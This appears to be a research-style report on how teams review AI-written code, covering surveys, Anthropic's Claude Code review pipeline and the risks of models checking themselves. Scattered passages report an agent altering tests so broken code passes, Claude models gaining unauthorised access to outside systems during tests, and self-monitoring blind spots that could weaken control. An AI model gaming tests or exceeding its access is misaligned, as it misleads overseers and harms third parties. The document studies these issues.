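In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, one respondent complained about changes that save the author ten minutes but take up an hour of the reviewer's time. When an author doesn't explain or test AI-written code, the reviewer has to work out what it is for and whether it works. The researchers call this transferred work "reviewability debt". 78% of respondents said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-written ones became common.

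Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who spent a median of about three hours a week on code review. Nearly half expected to spend more within five years, and 23% expected to spend less. In a discussion that Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed for *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, one team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each took half an hour, every reviewer would spend 12.5 hours a week on review.

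In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied how such pressure affects a team. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, narrowed them to those about code review, and had an AI model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. From these labels, they built a causal theory by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

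Much of the theory concerns how closely reviewers read code. They skim when changes pile up, and the polish of AI-written code makes them less careful. They also often can't ask anyone why the code works as it does, because no person chose to write it that way. Shallow reading makes future reviews worse, since reviewers learn the system by reading it closely and juniors learn from the comments of reviewers who know it well. One practitioner wrote that a review thread between a senior and a junior "shapes how that junior engineer approaches the next twenty PRs they write".

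The theory describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers present it as something to test. The large sample makes it less likely that they missed a common opinion, but those opinions could still be wrong. Bloggers read each other's posts, some sell review tools, and a claim that appears in 200 posts may come from a handful of people's experience.

The researchers' own data from public GitHub projects partly contradict the pessimistic account. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. However, for 40% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agent-written changes appear to get more or less independent review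 than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author rereading their own work.

Companies may be moving toward less review. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams adopted more AI. He stresses that this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone chose it. The figure could mean a rise from 10% of merges to 13%, or from 40% to 53%, which would be very different problems.

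### Rules that return work to the author

Baltes and colleagues searched the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News for the phrase "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output that looks competent, and analysed 1,154 posts. An AI tool labelled the posts by theme, then one of the researchers checked every label and changed 234 of them. People who use the phrase are already annoyed, so the posts are good evidence of which complaints and rules exist, but not of how common they are.

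The simplest rule is a size limit. One poster's colleagues refuse to review a pull request of 500 lines or more. In an extreme example from Osmani, the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated change that nobody had time to review. At 400 lines an hour, a single reading would take more than 30 hours. Under a size limit, an author who splits a 2,000-line change into five pieces has to understand it well enough to divide it sensibly, and the reviewer can reject the first piece before reading the other four. The limit doesn't by itself reduce the total amount of code.

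Other teams require authors to review their own changes before a colleague does, or to explain the code to the reviewer in a live conversation. A live explanation is harder to fake than a written description, which an AI tool can produce in seconds. But it takes two people's time, so it makes the most sense for risky changes.

Rahman and colleagues cite a count by Hora and Robbes, who found written AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose their use of AI.

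Reviewers also apply standards that nobody has written down. When Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what they required before reading an AI-written change, 66.5% chose passing automated tests, 57% a clear description and 42% evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the change. If they suspected a newcomer of submitting AI output and moving on, reviewers most often chose to ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding first.

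The table shows the share of respondents who said they were "likely" or "very likely" to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests.

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Additional tests | 80% | 62% |
| Restructuring that should leave behaviour unchanged | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
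| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is largest for restructuring, where the author mainly claims that the code's behavior hasn't changed. Tests can confirm this only for the cases they cover, so a reviewer has to rely on the author's care for the rest. The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation.

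In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated the code and its author about the same whether or not the label said the author had used AI. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves. In the earlier experiment where engineers rated an AI-using colleague 9% less competent, the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI.

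The two results are compatible because Butler and colleagues' labels named a human author who had used AI as a tool, whereas Rahman and colleagues asked about code that an AI had largely produced. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the label. Either way, disclosure seems to do authors little harm in a team where everyone uses AI, but that also means a disclosure rule alone may not make anyone read more carefully.

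### From a reviewer's complaint to a written rule

The rule that the submitter owns the code is the easiest to trace from complaint to policy, because one Reddit thread that Baltes and colleagues analysed shows every stage. Reviewers complained that submitters were sending them code nobody had read. One felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another said these submitters were using their reviewers to evaluate the AI's output and come up with its next prompt.

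One poster asked the developers who submitted a change whether they knew what their code did, found that they didn't, and refused to approve it. Some teams expected developers to review their own work first, and many posters endorsed the principle "It's not AI's code, it's my code". One poster quoted an organisation's written policy: "Ownership of a PR always rests with you." The policy also forbids shifting responsibility to AI.

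These posters presumably work in different places, so the thread doesn't show one team going through all the stages. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents describes the whole sequence within a team, though for a different kind of rule. Whenever a review comment leads to a meaningful change in the code, the team adds the lesson to the instruction file that its AI tool reads before starting work. A newcomer's tool will then follow the instruction even if the newcomer never saw the original comment.

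A developer in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said that everyone on his team had private instruction files for the AI at first, so they had to add shared ones for each project to keep everyone consistent. They later organised these into "skills", packages of instructions that the whole team uses. When researchers asked him to find and explain part of a program he had just built, he was as quick as participants who had written their code by hand, although he had typed very little of his own. He knew where to look because the AI had followed his team's conventions.

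Such files spread mistakes as efficiently as good advice. The paper cites an analysis of 238 public skill files, which found that over 99% broke at least one recommended practice and that early flaws were rarely fixed. The files also contain instructions for the AI, not the reviewer, so a team can write excellent ones and still have nobody who checks whether the AI followed them.

It is less clear how much written rules improve reviews. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' sample wrote that reviews get better when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse, because authors know they own the output. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews. But maintainers who care enough to write a policy probably also write longer comments, so this is weak evidence that the policies helped.

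### Seniors and easy approvals

Butler and colleagues also varied the author's rank in their experiment. Reviewers saw the same code under the name of a Level 1 engineer, the most junior grade, or a Principal, who is much more senior. They rated the Principal's code as better, more readable and more secure, and senior reviewers did this about as much as junior ones. The differences were small, roughly 0.15 standard deviations for the code and 0.18 for the author's competence. Reviewers left about as many comments in both cases. The researchers had planted bugs in three of the four pieces of code but didn't analyse whether reviewers found them, so it isn't clear whether a senior author's name makes reviewers miss more.

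The difference between ranks may be larger in practice. Butler and colleagues cite a study of two million reviews at Google, in which senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of getting strong pushback than junior ones. Seniors may write better code, but by a very rough estimate, bias accounts for a third of the gap.

There is less evidence about seniors who approve code without reading it or skip review altogether. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that seniors are "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens or what juniors do after seeing it.

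Exempting a senior developer from a check can be reasonable and still set a bad example for juniors. In the payments team example, a check was worth making only if more than 1.2% of changes had a serious error. If 0.5% of a senior's AI-assisted changes have one, she can sensibly merge them without that check. A junior with a 2% error rate still needs it, but he may copy her because he can see that she skips the check and can't see her error rate.

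A company could avoid this by basing the exemption on each engineer's record and telling everyone that it does. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, says it does something similar. Its chief executive told Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents...*, that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review loses the exemption until their record improves. He gave no figures on how well this works.

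Reviewers of any rank may also become more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code in public projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their first reviews to their last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

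Yu and colleagues think this looks more like habit than justified trust, because people who had only learned that the code was good would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. However, comments usually point out problems, so even careful reviewers would comment less on better code. All the main agents were updated during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so their results fit both explanations about equally well. The results could also be consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that more agent-written changes now get a human review, since each review could still be lighter than before.

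### Who reads every line, and which teams have standards

A quarter of the 116 Bangladeshi developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. Experienced programmers were far more likely to read the code thoroughly.

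| Programming experience | Share who read every line |
|---|---|
| Up to 7 years | 10% to 13%, depending on the group |
| 8 to 15 years | 50% |
| More than 15 years | 53% |

The two most experienced groups contained only 41 people, so the percentages could easily be off by 15 points or more, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is also based on what people say they do. The study's researchers also watched 14 developers work, and the three they identified as reading every generated file all had about two years of industry experience.

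The share stays flat over the first seven years, although one would expect it to rise gradually if juniors readily copied their seniors' reading habits. One possible reason is that juniors see a senior approve the code but don't see the half hour of reading beforehand. Another is that older programmers learned to read code closely before AI tools existed, and younger ones may never pick up the habit. The study surveyed everyone only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

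Most organisations lack clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Kerner reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which only 14% said their organisation had such standards. Another 42% had guidelines that people applied inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself. New engineers at most of these organisations therefore have to learn what is expected in practice from whoever reviews their first few changes.

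In the same survey, 47% said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% gave both answers. The human review is often fairly light, since 58% said reviewers understood a change's intent but not every detail. As in the experiments with two people checking one system, a second check adds little if both checkers miss the same errors. One developer surveyed by Dorner and colleagues expected this problem when an AI reviews its own code.

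CodeRabbit, which sponsored the LeadDev survey, benefits if managers believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed. That interest is a reason for caution about the finding that 45% called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. The figure on standards is less obviously good for CodeRabbit's sales, though companies without standards are also potential customers.

When asked who is responsible if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. The ownership rule is popular, but about half of the respondents didn't choose it for this case, where it would matter most.

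### Advice from outside the firm

Developers also learn from strangers how to treat AI tools. For *It would work for me too* (2022), Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August of that year about online communities where people discussed tools such as GitHub Copilot. The tools have changed a lot since then, but people still learn from each other's demonstrations and complaints.

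Participants wanted to see someone use a tool on a real project, including when it failed. One decided to try Copilot after watching a video of someone using it. Another read that the tool Tabnine had written 20% to 30% of someone's code, found that it mostly just completed lines, and gave up on it. Votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow reassured people that others had used a piece of code successfully, but Copilot's suggestions offered no such reassurance.

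Some stories about AI tools lead developers to check code as well as use the tools. After reading about a security breach that involved Copilot's code, one participant decided to spend more time verifying code before publishing it. Another, who saw negative reports, tried to reproduce the failures instead of abandoning the tool. These responses are evidence against the hypothesis that acceptance spreads more easily than checking, at least online, where people post about failures in detail. However, Cheng and colleagues recruited people who already took part in online communities, and didn't observe whether they checked more.

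Bad examples can spread the same way. Osmani describes a post by an engineer who, two weeks into a job at a large company, was spending the days pressing enter on code that nobody read. More than eight million people saw the post. Some will have taken it as a warning, but others may have concluded that large companies now work this way.

### Whether someone should read every line

Osmani used to advise people to review every line of generated code, but he withdrew that advice in September 2026. He still thinks every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that careful human reading is no longer the only way to review it, or always the best. He thinks how quickly a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. He acknowledges that he isn't neutral, since he helps build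 a tool that writes code.

The earlier rule for when a check pays shows why he could be right about some code and wrong about other code. Suppose an hour of an engineer's time costs $100 and 2% of changes contain a serious error. Reading all 400 lines of a change takes an hour and catches 60% of such errors. Reading only the 100 riskiest lines takes 15 minutes and catches 45%. The other 300 lines then cost $75 to read and catch another 15%. If an error costs $10,000, reading them saves

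0.02 × 0.15 × $10,000 = $30

which is less than it costs. If an error costs $100,000, reading them saves $300 and is clearly worthwhile. The break-even point is an error that costs $25,000.

The case for reading all AI-written code is strongest where tests miss errors. One developer in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reported an AI-written fix that silently disabled the checks on users' input. Posters in Baltes and colleagues' sample described an agent that altered the tests so that broken code would pass, and a code change that skipped most of a system's authorisation checks. A reviewer who looks only at the test results would approve all three. Developers who said they read carefully also reported accepting fewer buggy changes, although they may differ from other developers in other ways too.

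The calculation leaves out that people who read code also come to understand it. In another article, Osmani asks how an engineer on call at 2 a.m. will debug code that even its author can't explain. The reviewer doesn't necessarily have to read every line to prevent this. If the author has read and understood all of the code, as the ownership rule requires, the reviewer can concentrate on the risky parts and ask questions about the rest. People would disagree much less about line-by-line reading if they said whether they meant the author or the reviewer.

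Selective reading seems the better rule for most code, and Anthropic's engineers already work roughly this way, but it only works if reviewers know which lines to read. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer review, and only 22% said their organisation tracks the defects that reach production. Teams that don't track these defects could read the wrong lines for a long time before finding out. Junior programmers may have particular trouble, because experienced programmers probably learned which lines are safe to skip by reading many of them.

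## How Anthropic's engineers came to read less of Claude's code

Anthropic's engineers build the Claude models and use them to write most of their own software, so they had to decide earlier than most teams which code a person should read. They released their coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said that at first she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no. By October 2026, Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and some changes could enter the shared codebase without human approval.

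Anthropic has described this shift in unusual detail. But nearly all the evidence comes from the company, which sells the tools in question.

### What engineers said in August 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them and an analysis of 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking and others light checking, so the figure doesn't show how much code went unread.

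The interviewees mostly handed over work that was easy to check, unimportant or boring. This fits the earlier rule for when a check pays.

Many engineers said they came to trust Claude with harder work over time. One compared this to Google Maps, at first useful only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute, detours included. However, a mistake in code may go unnoticed for months, much longer than a wrong route would.

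The transcripts also suggest that trust grew. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took in a session without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2. People also sent fewer messages per session, down from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became harder. However, they may have read the finished code as closely as before.

The survey relied on volunteers. Posts in internal chat channels brought in 68 responses, and direct messages to 207 people brought in another 64. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. Answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic warns that employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. They may also have exaggerated how much they checked its code, since few employees would want to tell a company known for its concern with AI safety that they accept code unread. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which were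 much weaker than today's models.

### The paradox of supervision

Using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it takes coding skills people may lose by letting Claude do the coding. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely.

A security engineer described a fix Claude had come up with as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a gifted beginner. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem, so a reviewer without it might have admired the fix and approved it.

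Some engineers occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay sharp. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, and another thought the worry made sense only if coding would someday go back to the way it was. Even if those two are right about writing code, they could be wrong about judging it. If automated checks take over the routine cases, people are left with the difficult ones and get less of the ordinary practice that prepared them for those. An engineer who used to read 20 simple changes and two risky ones each week may now read only the risky ones, with a weaker sense of what normal code looks like.

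### How the team withdrew human review

Wu told Willison in July 2026 that the Claude Code team had spent more than six months reducing human review. At first, people reviewed everything. Then the team identified files where the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues" and stopped requiring a person to review changes to them. Code owners, who are responsible for particular parts of the program, still review every change to the most critical parts by hand. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases that future versions of the AI reviewer have to pass.

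This is a sensible way to work toward calibrated reliance, because the team judged the reviewer separately for different kinds of code. But even if the AI reviewer caught all 50 issues that people had found in a set of files, it could still miss up to about 6% of such issues, at the usual 95% confidence. The comparison also can't reveal errors that both the people and the AI missed. Once people stop reading those files, the team learns about the reviewer's mistakes mainly from failures that somebody notices.

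Engineers also stopped approving Claude's actions one by one. Since January 2026, Anthropic's staff have had an "auto mode", in which a separate Claude model judges whether to allow each action. According to Wu, almost everyone at the company uses it. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar no longer remembered pressing "yes" and "allow", and remarked on "how much amnesia we have". The change may well have improved safety, since people who approve prompts all day probably stop reading them. But an engineer who joins now will rarely see a colleague question what Claude is about to do.

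### One change, from request to release

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) describes the process as it stood in October. When an engineer asks Claude to fix a menu that freezes, for example, Claude writes the fix, builds the program, runs its tests and shows the output. A second agent, which has not seen the first agent's work on the problem, then reviews the change before the engineer opens a pull request.

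Once the pull request is open, automated tests run on several kinds of computer, and any failure blocks the change. A group of Claude agents searches the code for bugs, and other agents vote on whether each finding is real. A separate AI review looks for security problems. The engineer can't merge the change until the findings from both reviews are dealt with.

A classifier then estimates the risk and requires approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the program always need a person's approval. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, these parts include billing and the software that installs updates, and an AI agent's approval never counts as a person's.

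The menu fix would probably need no one's approval. After it passes the tests again alongside other recent changes, Anthropic's employees try it. It then goes out to users on the "latest" release channel, and later to those on the "stable" channel. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. If the fix breaks something, they can switch the new code off, correct it or restore the old version.

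The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. A change can therefore meet the goal even if only the person who requested it has looked at it, and that person need not have read every line.

Cost helps explain why a team would want this. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of an AI review at $15 to $25. In the payments example, an engineer's $60 check was worth it only if more than 1.2% of changes had a serious error. For an equally good AI review at $20, the threshold is 0.4%. An engineer's check saves less once the AI has reviewed a change, so it makes sense to keep her time for the risky changes, provided the classifier can identify them.

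### What the fall in reverts shows

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If AI review had been missing many obvious bugs, that share would probably have risen. But the number of reverts can rise even when the share falls.

Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50 of them (5%), then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60 (3%). The share reverted fell by 40%, but the total rose by 20%. With twice as many changes, the share has to halve to keep the total level. A manager who cares about the quality of each change can be pleased, but the engineers who deal with the failures have more work. Wang makes a similar point that the team doesn't save human time if people spend it repairing bad code instead of reviewing code.

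The share could also fall without any improvement in review. Suppose that in September the team merged the same 1,000 ordinary changes and reverted 5% of them, but also merged 1,000 small fixes and reverted 1% of those. It would have reverted 60 of 2,000 changes, which is again 3%. Something like this may have happened, because by July a version of Claude that staff can use from Slack was landing 65% of the team's product changes, and one of its jobs is to watch for bug reports and propose fixes. Comparing changes of similar size and risk would show how much of the fall came from easier work.

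Another possible explanation is that Claude became better at writing code, so there were fewer errors for reviewers to catch. Engineers may also have become more likely to correct a faulty change than to revert it, since Claude can write a correction quickly. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether AI reviewers are as good as human ones.

Merging twice as many changes also does not mean producing twice as much useful software. Osmani cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but their productivity had risen by only about 12% in a year.

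### Errors that a revert count misses

Before a team reverts a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is the best response. This process works well when a program crashes on opening or a button does nothing, especially if thousands of people use the new version straight away.

Counting reverts is a poor way to detect a security hole that no attacker has found yet, a bill that is wrong by a few cents, or duplicated code that makes the next change harder. Engineers may never revert a change whose fault appears only in combination with four others. Incident counts have a similar gap because they include only harm that has already happened and that somebody recognised.

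Automated tests can miss faults as well. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) warns that tests of small pieces of a program can all pass while the feature is broken, because neither the agent nor the tests covered the whole task. He prefers tests that go through everything a user would do, such as putting an item in a cart and paying for it. He also warns that if tests sometimes fail for no reason, agents learn to rerun them instead of fixing the code.

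A random audit would catch some of the errors that reverts miss. Experienced engineers could closely read 300 of the changes that merged without human approval. If they found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such changes contained one. That might be good enough for Claude Code. Anthropic's separate main repository took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September, so an error rate of 1% there would mean at least 300 serious errors a day. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 readings. That would take a lot of engineers' time, but they could spread the work over a year.

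### Claude as its own reviewer

paddo considers the process a good one but objects that every AI reviewer in it is Claude. If Claude has a blind spot, adding more Claude agents won't help. Suppose there are 100 bugs, of which Claude never notices 10, and each agent has an 80% chance of finding any of the other 90. One agent misses 28 bugs on average. Five agents together miss about 10, and so would fifty. A different company's model that noticed half of those 10 would cut the number to five.

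The developer's records offer some support for this. Over five weeks, models from other companies did 51 reviews of code changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of those reviews, they found a serious bug that Claude then confirmed, including a refund that the program counted twice and a file path that let one user read another's files. A team could easily go months without reverting the code that caused either of these bugs.

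The 29 out of 51 figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. The serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the code had changed since Claude's review, and Claude had been working at medium effort. Most importantly, there was no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs. In a separate test, however, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time. Adding a different model is probably worth the small cost, even if the benefit is much smaller than paddo's records suggest.

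The published process partly addresses this criticism. Ordinary tests don't share Claude's blind spots unless Claude wrote them, people still approve the riskiest changes, and the team tests its reviewer against past incidents. But the tests based on past incidents cover only blind spots that have already caused one. Blind spots matter more in Claude Code than in most software because it includes the permission checks that limit what Claude can do on an engineer's computer. If Claude introduced a flaw in those checks and then overlooked it, staff could lose some control over Claude without knowing it. Requiring a code owner to review changes to those checks is a good precaution.

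Reviewing agents can also go on reviewing a change for too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the team responded by having the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink the change.

InfoQ also highlights the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. This doesn't support the headline's claim that nobody needs one. Most large programs were already too big for one person to keep in mind long before AI, but each part usually had an author who had once understood it. If Claude both wrote and reviewed a part, there may never have been a person who understood it.

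### How new engineers learn what to check

A new engineer on the Claude Code team learns the standard partly from the software. At the hospital with three radiology departments, doctors could follow the guidelines and still handle disagreements with the AI however they liked. The Claude Code team's system blocks a change until the required checks have passed, so she can't copy a colleague who skips them. But when the system requires no human approval, she also learns that the company accepts the change without a colleague reading it.

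She also hears what leaders say. Wu told Willison that the team was trying to reach a point where people didn't need to be in the loop. Anyone who hears that from a senior colleague may reasonably conclude that reading code is a temporary need and not a skill worth developing.

In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026), the director of engineering for Claude Code, gives a more cautious version, summarising the norm for code review as "trust but verify". Claude handles style, bugs and tests, while people review matters that need expertise, such as security and legal risk. Some rules are compulsory, such as using Claude Code, but small groups decide for themselves which tasks to hand to Claude first. New managers start out as ordinary engineers who ship code, so they can set a visible example. What juniors learn from it depends on whether they can see how the manager checks her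 work.

Teams can use shared instruction files to pass lessons to the tool as well as to people. Osmani suggests that if an agent repeatedly fails a test that looks for users' data in the program's records, the team should add a rule to CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude reads before it starts work. Every engineer's Claude then has the rule, so the lesson can spread to the whole team's code, but engineers who never open the file may not learn why the rule exists or get better at spotting the problem.

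Engineers learn from their peers in Slack, where much of the work with Claude happens in channels that the whole company can see. Wu said that people "just observe how others use it" and follow the same norms. She described asking Claude to build a feature and post a recording of the result. Designers then ask Claude for changes before engineers finish the work. A newcomer can watch colleagues find fault with Claude's output, which is rare in offices where only the finished product is visible. Shihipar thought this openness reduced sloppy work. That supports the hypothesis that checking spreads when people can see it, but it is only the impression of someone who helps make the product. Slack channels also don't show which lines of code someone read. Two people programming side by side, even for an hour over lunch, would see more of that.

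Sometimes no person sees the work. In an account from the technology publisher O'Reilly, a teammate's Claude fixed a problem that Wu hadn't got round to. She learned of it only because her own Claude found that his had already merged the fix.

None of these accounts measures which route has the most influence. The written rules probably matter most for whether people review code, because the team changed them deliberately and the software enforces them. How carefully people review is more likely to depend on colleagues.

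### Fewer questions for senior engineers

In the 2025 interviews, people described asking Claude first about things they once asked colleagues. Fung later made this a norm on the Claude Code team, where people ask Claude about a piece of code before looking for its author. One interviewee estimated that they now took 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, but also said they asked far more questions than before. If someone who used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week now asks 30 and takes 85% to Claude, colleagues still get four or five. About half of the interviewees said that their collaboration with colleagues hadn't changed.

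Still, losing even half of these conversations could weaken senior modelling. A junior who asks a senior engineer why a test keeps failing gets an answer, but she may also see the senior distrust the error message and open a file she hadn't thought of. Claude can explain the failure too, perhaps more clearly, but asking Claude when to doubt it is a poor substitute for watching someone who has caught its mistakes. Seniors would also miss the questions that show them what juniors don't understand.

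The evidence that juniors learn faster with Claude is thin. One senior engineer told Anthropic that it was sad to get fewer questions from junior people, but that they "definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster". This is one person's impression, though it deserves some weight because the engineer regretted the change. Fung reports that new engineers now ship real code in their first week. That shows how soon they become productive, but not how much they have learned, since Claude helps with every change.

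Another interviewee said that Claude could let people skip the stage where they learn by solving an easy case before struggling with a harder one. A senior engineer said that someone earlier in their career would need "a lot of deliberate effort" to keep developing instead of blindly accepting the output. The optimist may also be right, because a junior engineer can learn how a system works quickly but take much longer to recognize the ways it fails.

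Anthropic could test this with its new engineers. A random half would take three questions a week to a senior colleague before asking Claude, and the rest would ask whomever they liked. After six months, both groups would look for planted errors in code Claude had written. The company could also test how well each group understood the system, since the group that found more errors might understand it less well.

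### Selling the process to other companies

Anthropic encourages other companies to work this way. Fung advises engineering leaders to track how quickly new staff become effective, how long changes take to merge, and how many changes involve Claude. She warns against mistaking output for success, but a company could do well on all three measures while checking hardly any code.

Some of the company's teaching is more conservative than its practice. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, a lesson in its online academy, tells a team's technical lead to write a policy for the AI reviewer and decide when a person must be involved. In the setup it describes, the AI's findings alone don't approve or block a change, which still needs a code owner's approval.

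In November 2026, Anthropic began selling more of the process. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) presents three agents that review, fix and approve changes. Each team writes a policy for the approving agent, which can let it approve routine changes on its own. The next day, in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) explained how developers could start using parts of Claude Ship without an administrator's help. He suggests running the AI reviewer several times to learn what it catches and where it goes wrong. The command that opens and looks after a pull request won't commit changes to the files that contain Claude's rules, so a person has to commit those separately.

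*Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends most customers first run the approving agent in observe-only mode. This resembles Wu's gradual approach and could give a team good evidence about its own code. But if reviewers see Claude's findings before they read a change, they may look less closely, as the inspectors who worked after a robot did. The team would then learn that Claude and the reviewers agree, but not whether either is right. Having some reviewers read the change before they see Claude's findings would avoid this.

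In its description of the reviewing agent, Anthropic cites the fall in Claude Code's reverts, but it acknowledges that AI review is only one layer of the Claude Code team's process and warns that the product may miss bugs. Customers don't get thousands of employees who try each version first, or a team that improves the reviewer after every incident. Many also have errors that they can't undo by restoring old code, such as a bank's payments to the wrong people or a wrong dose that a clinic's patient has already taken.

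In its published endorsement, the car retailer Carvana, a pilot customer, praises the time its teams save on review feedback but doesn't mention errors. Large customers can claim at least $10,000 in credits, which they have to use within 30 days. A month is long enough to find out whether engineers like the product, but many of the errors that matter most will take longer to appear. Before letting Claude approve changes, a company could begin recording who or what reviewed each one, so that when a bug turns up a year later, it can see which checks the change passed.

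## Outside review and internal dissent at AI developers

At a company that builds AI models, the software under review includes the models themselves. Staff use one model to write training code for the next, build tests of how it behaves and read through records of what it did. How readily they accept a model's work therefore affects how the next model is trained and tested, as well as the code they ship.

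### When a tool helps to check itself

In most workplaces, an AI tool and the check on it fail independently. If a tool misses a blood clot on a scan, a radiologist still writes the report. At an AI developer, however, an engineer might ask a model to write a test of whether its successor follows instructions. If a mistake in the test lets bad behaviour pass, the successor looks safer than it is, so staff check its work less, and it then helps write the next round of tests. Accepting the first test without reading it could therefore do far more harm than accepting a fix to a software menu the same way.

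The fault is also harder to notice. Suppose 2% of a model's work contains a serious error and a separate monitor misses 10% of those errors, so that 0.2% of the work is wrong without anyone knowing. Now suppose the model monitors itself, and in a quarter of cases whatever caused the error also makes the monitor miss it. The share of work with an unnoticed error becomes

0.02 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.65%

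which is more than three times as high. Meanwhile, the monitor raises a quarter fewer correct alerts, and staff could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is partly about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The measures it lists for limiting the harm include reviews of pull requests and automated monitoring of how staff use the models. Claude already does much of the code review for at least one of the company's main products. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, but while that review may be useful, it isn't independent evidence about Claude.

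Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a gap in an automated check that initially went unnoticed. Last July, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems in three incidents, while taking cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. To find such incidents quickly among about 141,000 transcripts, staff relied on an AI agent to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the gap in August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

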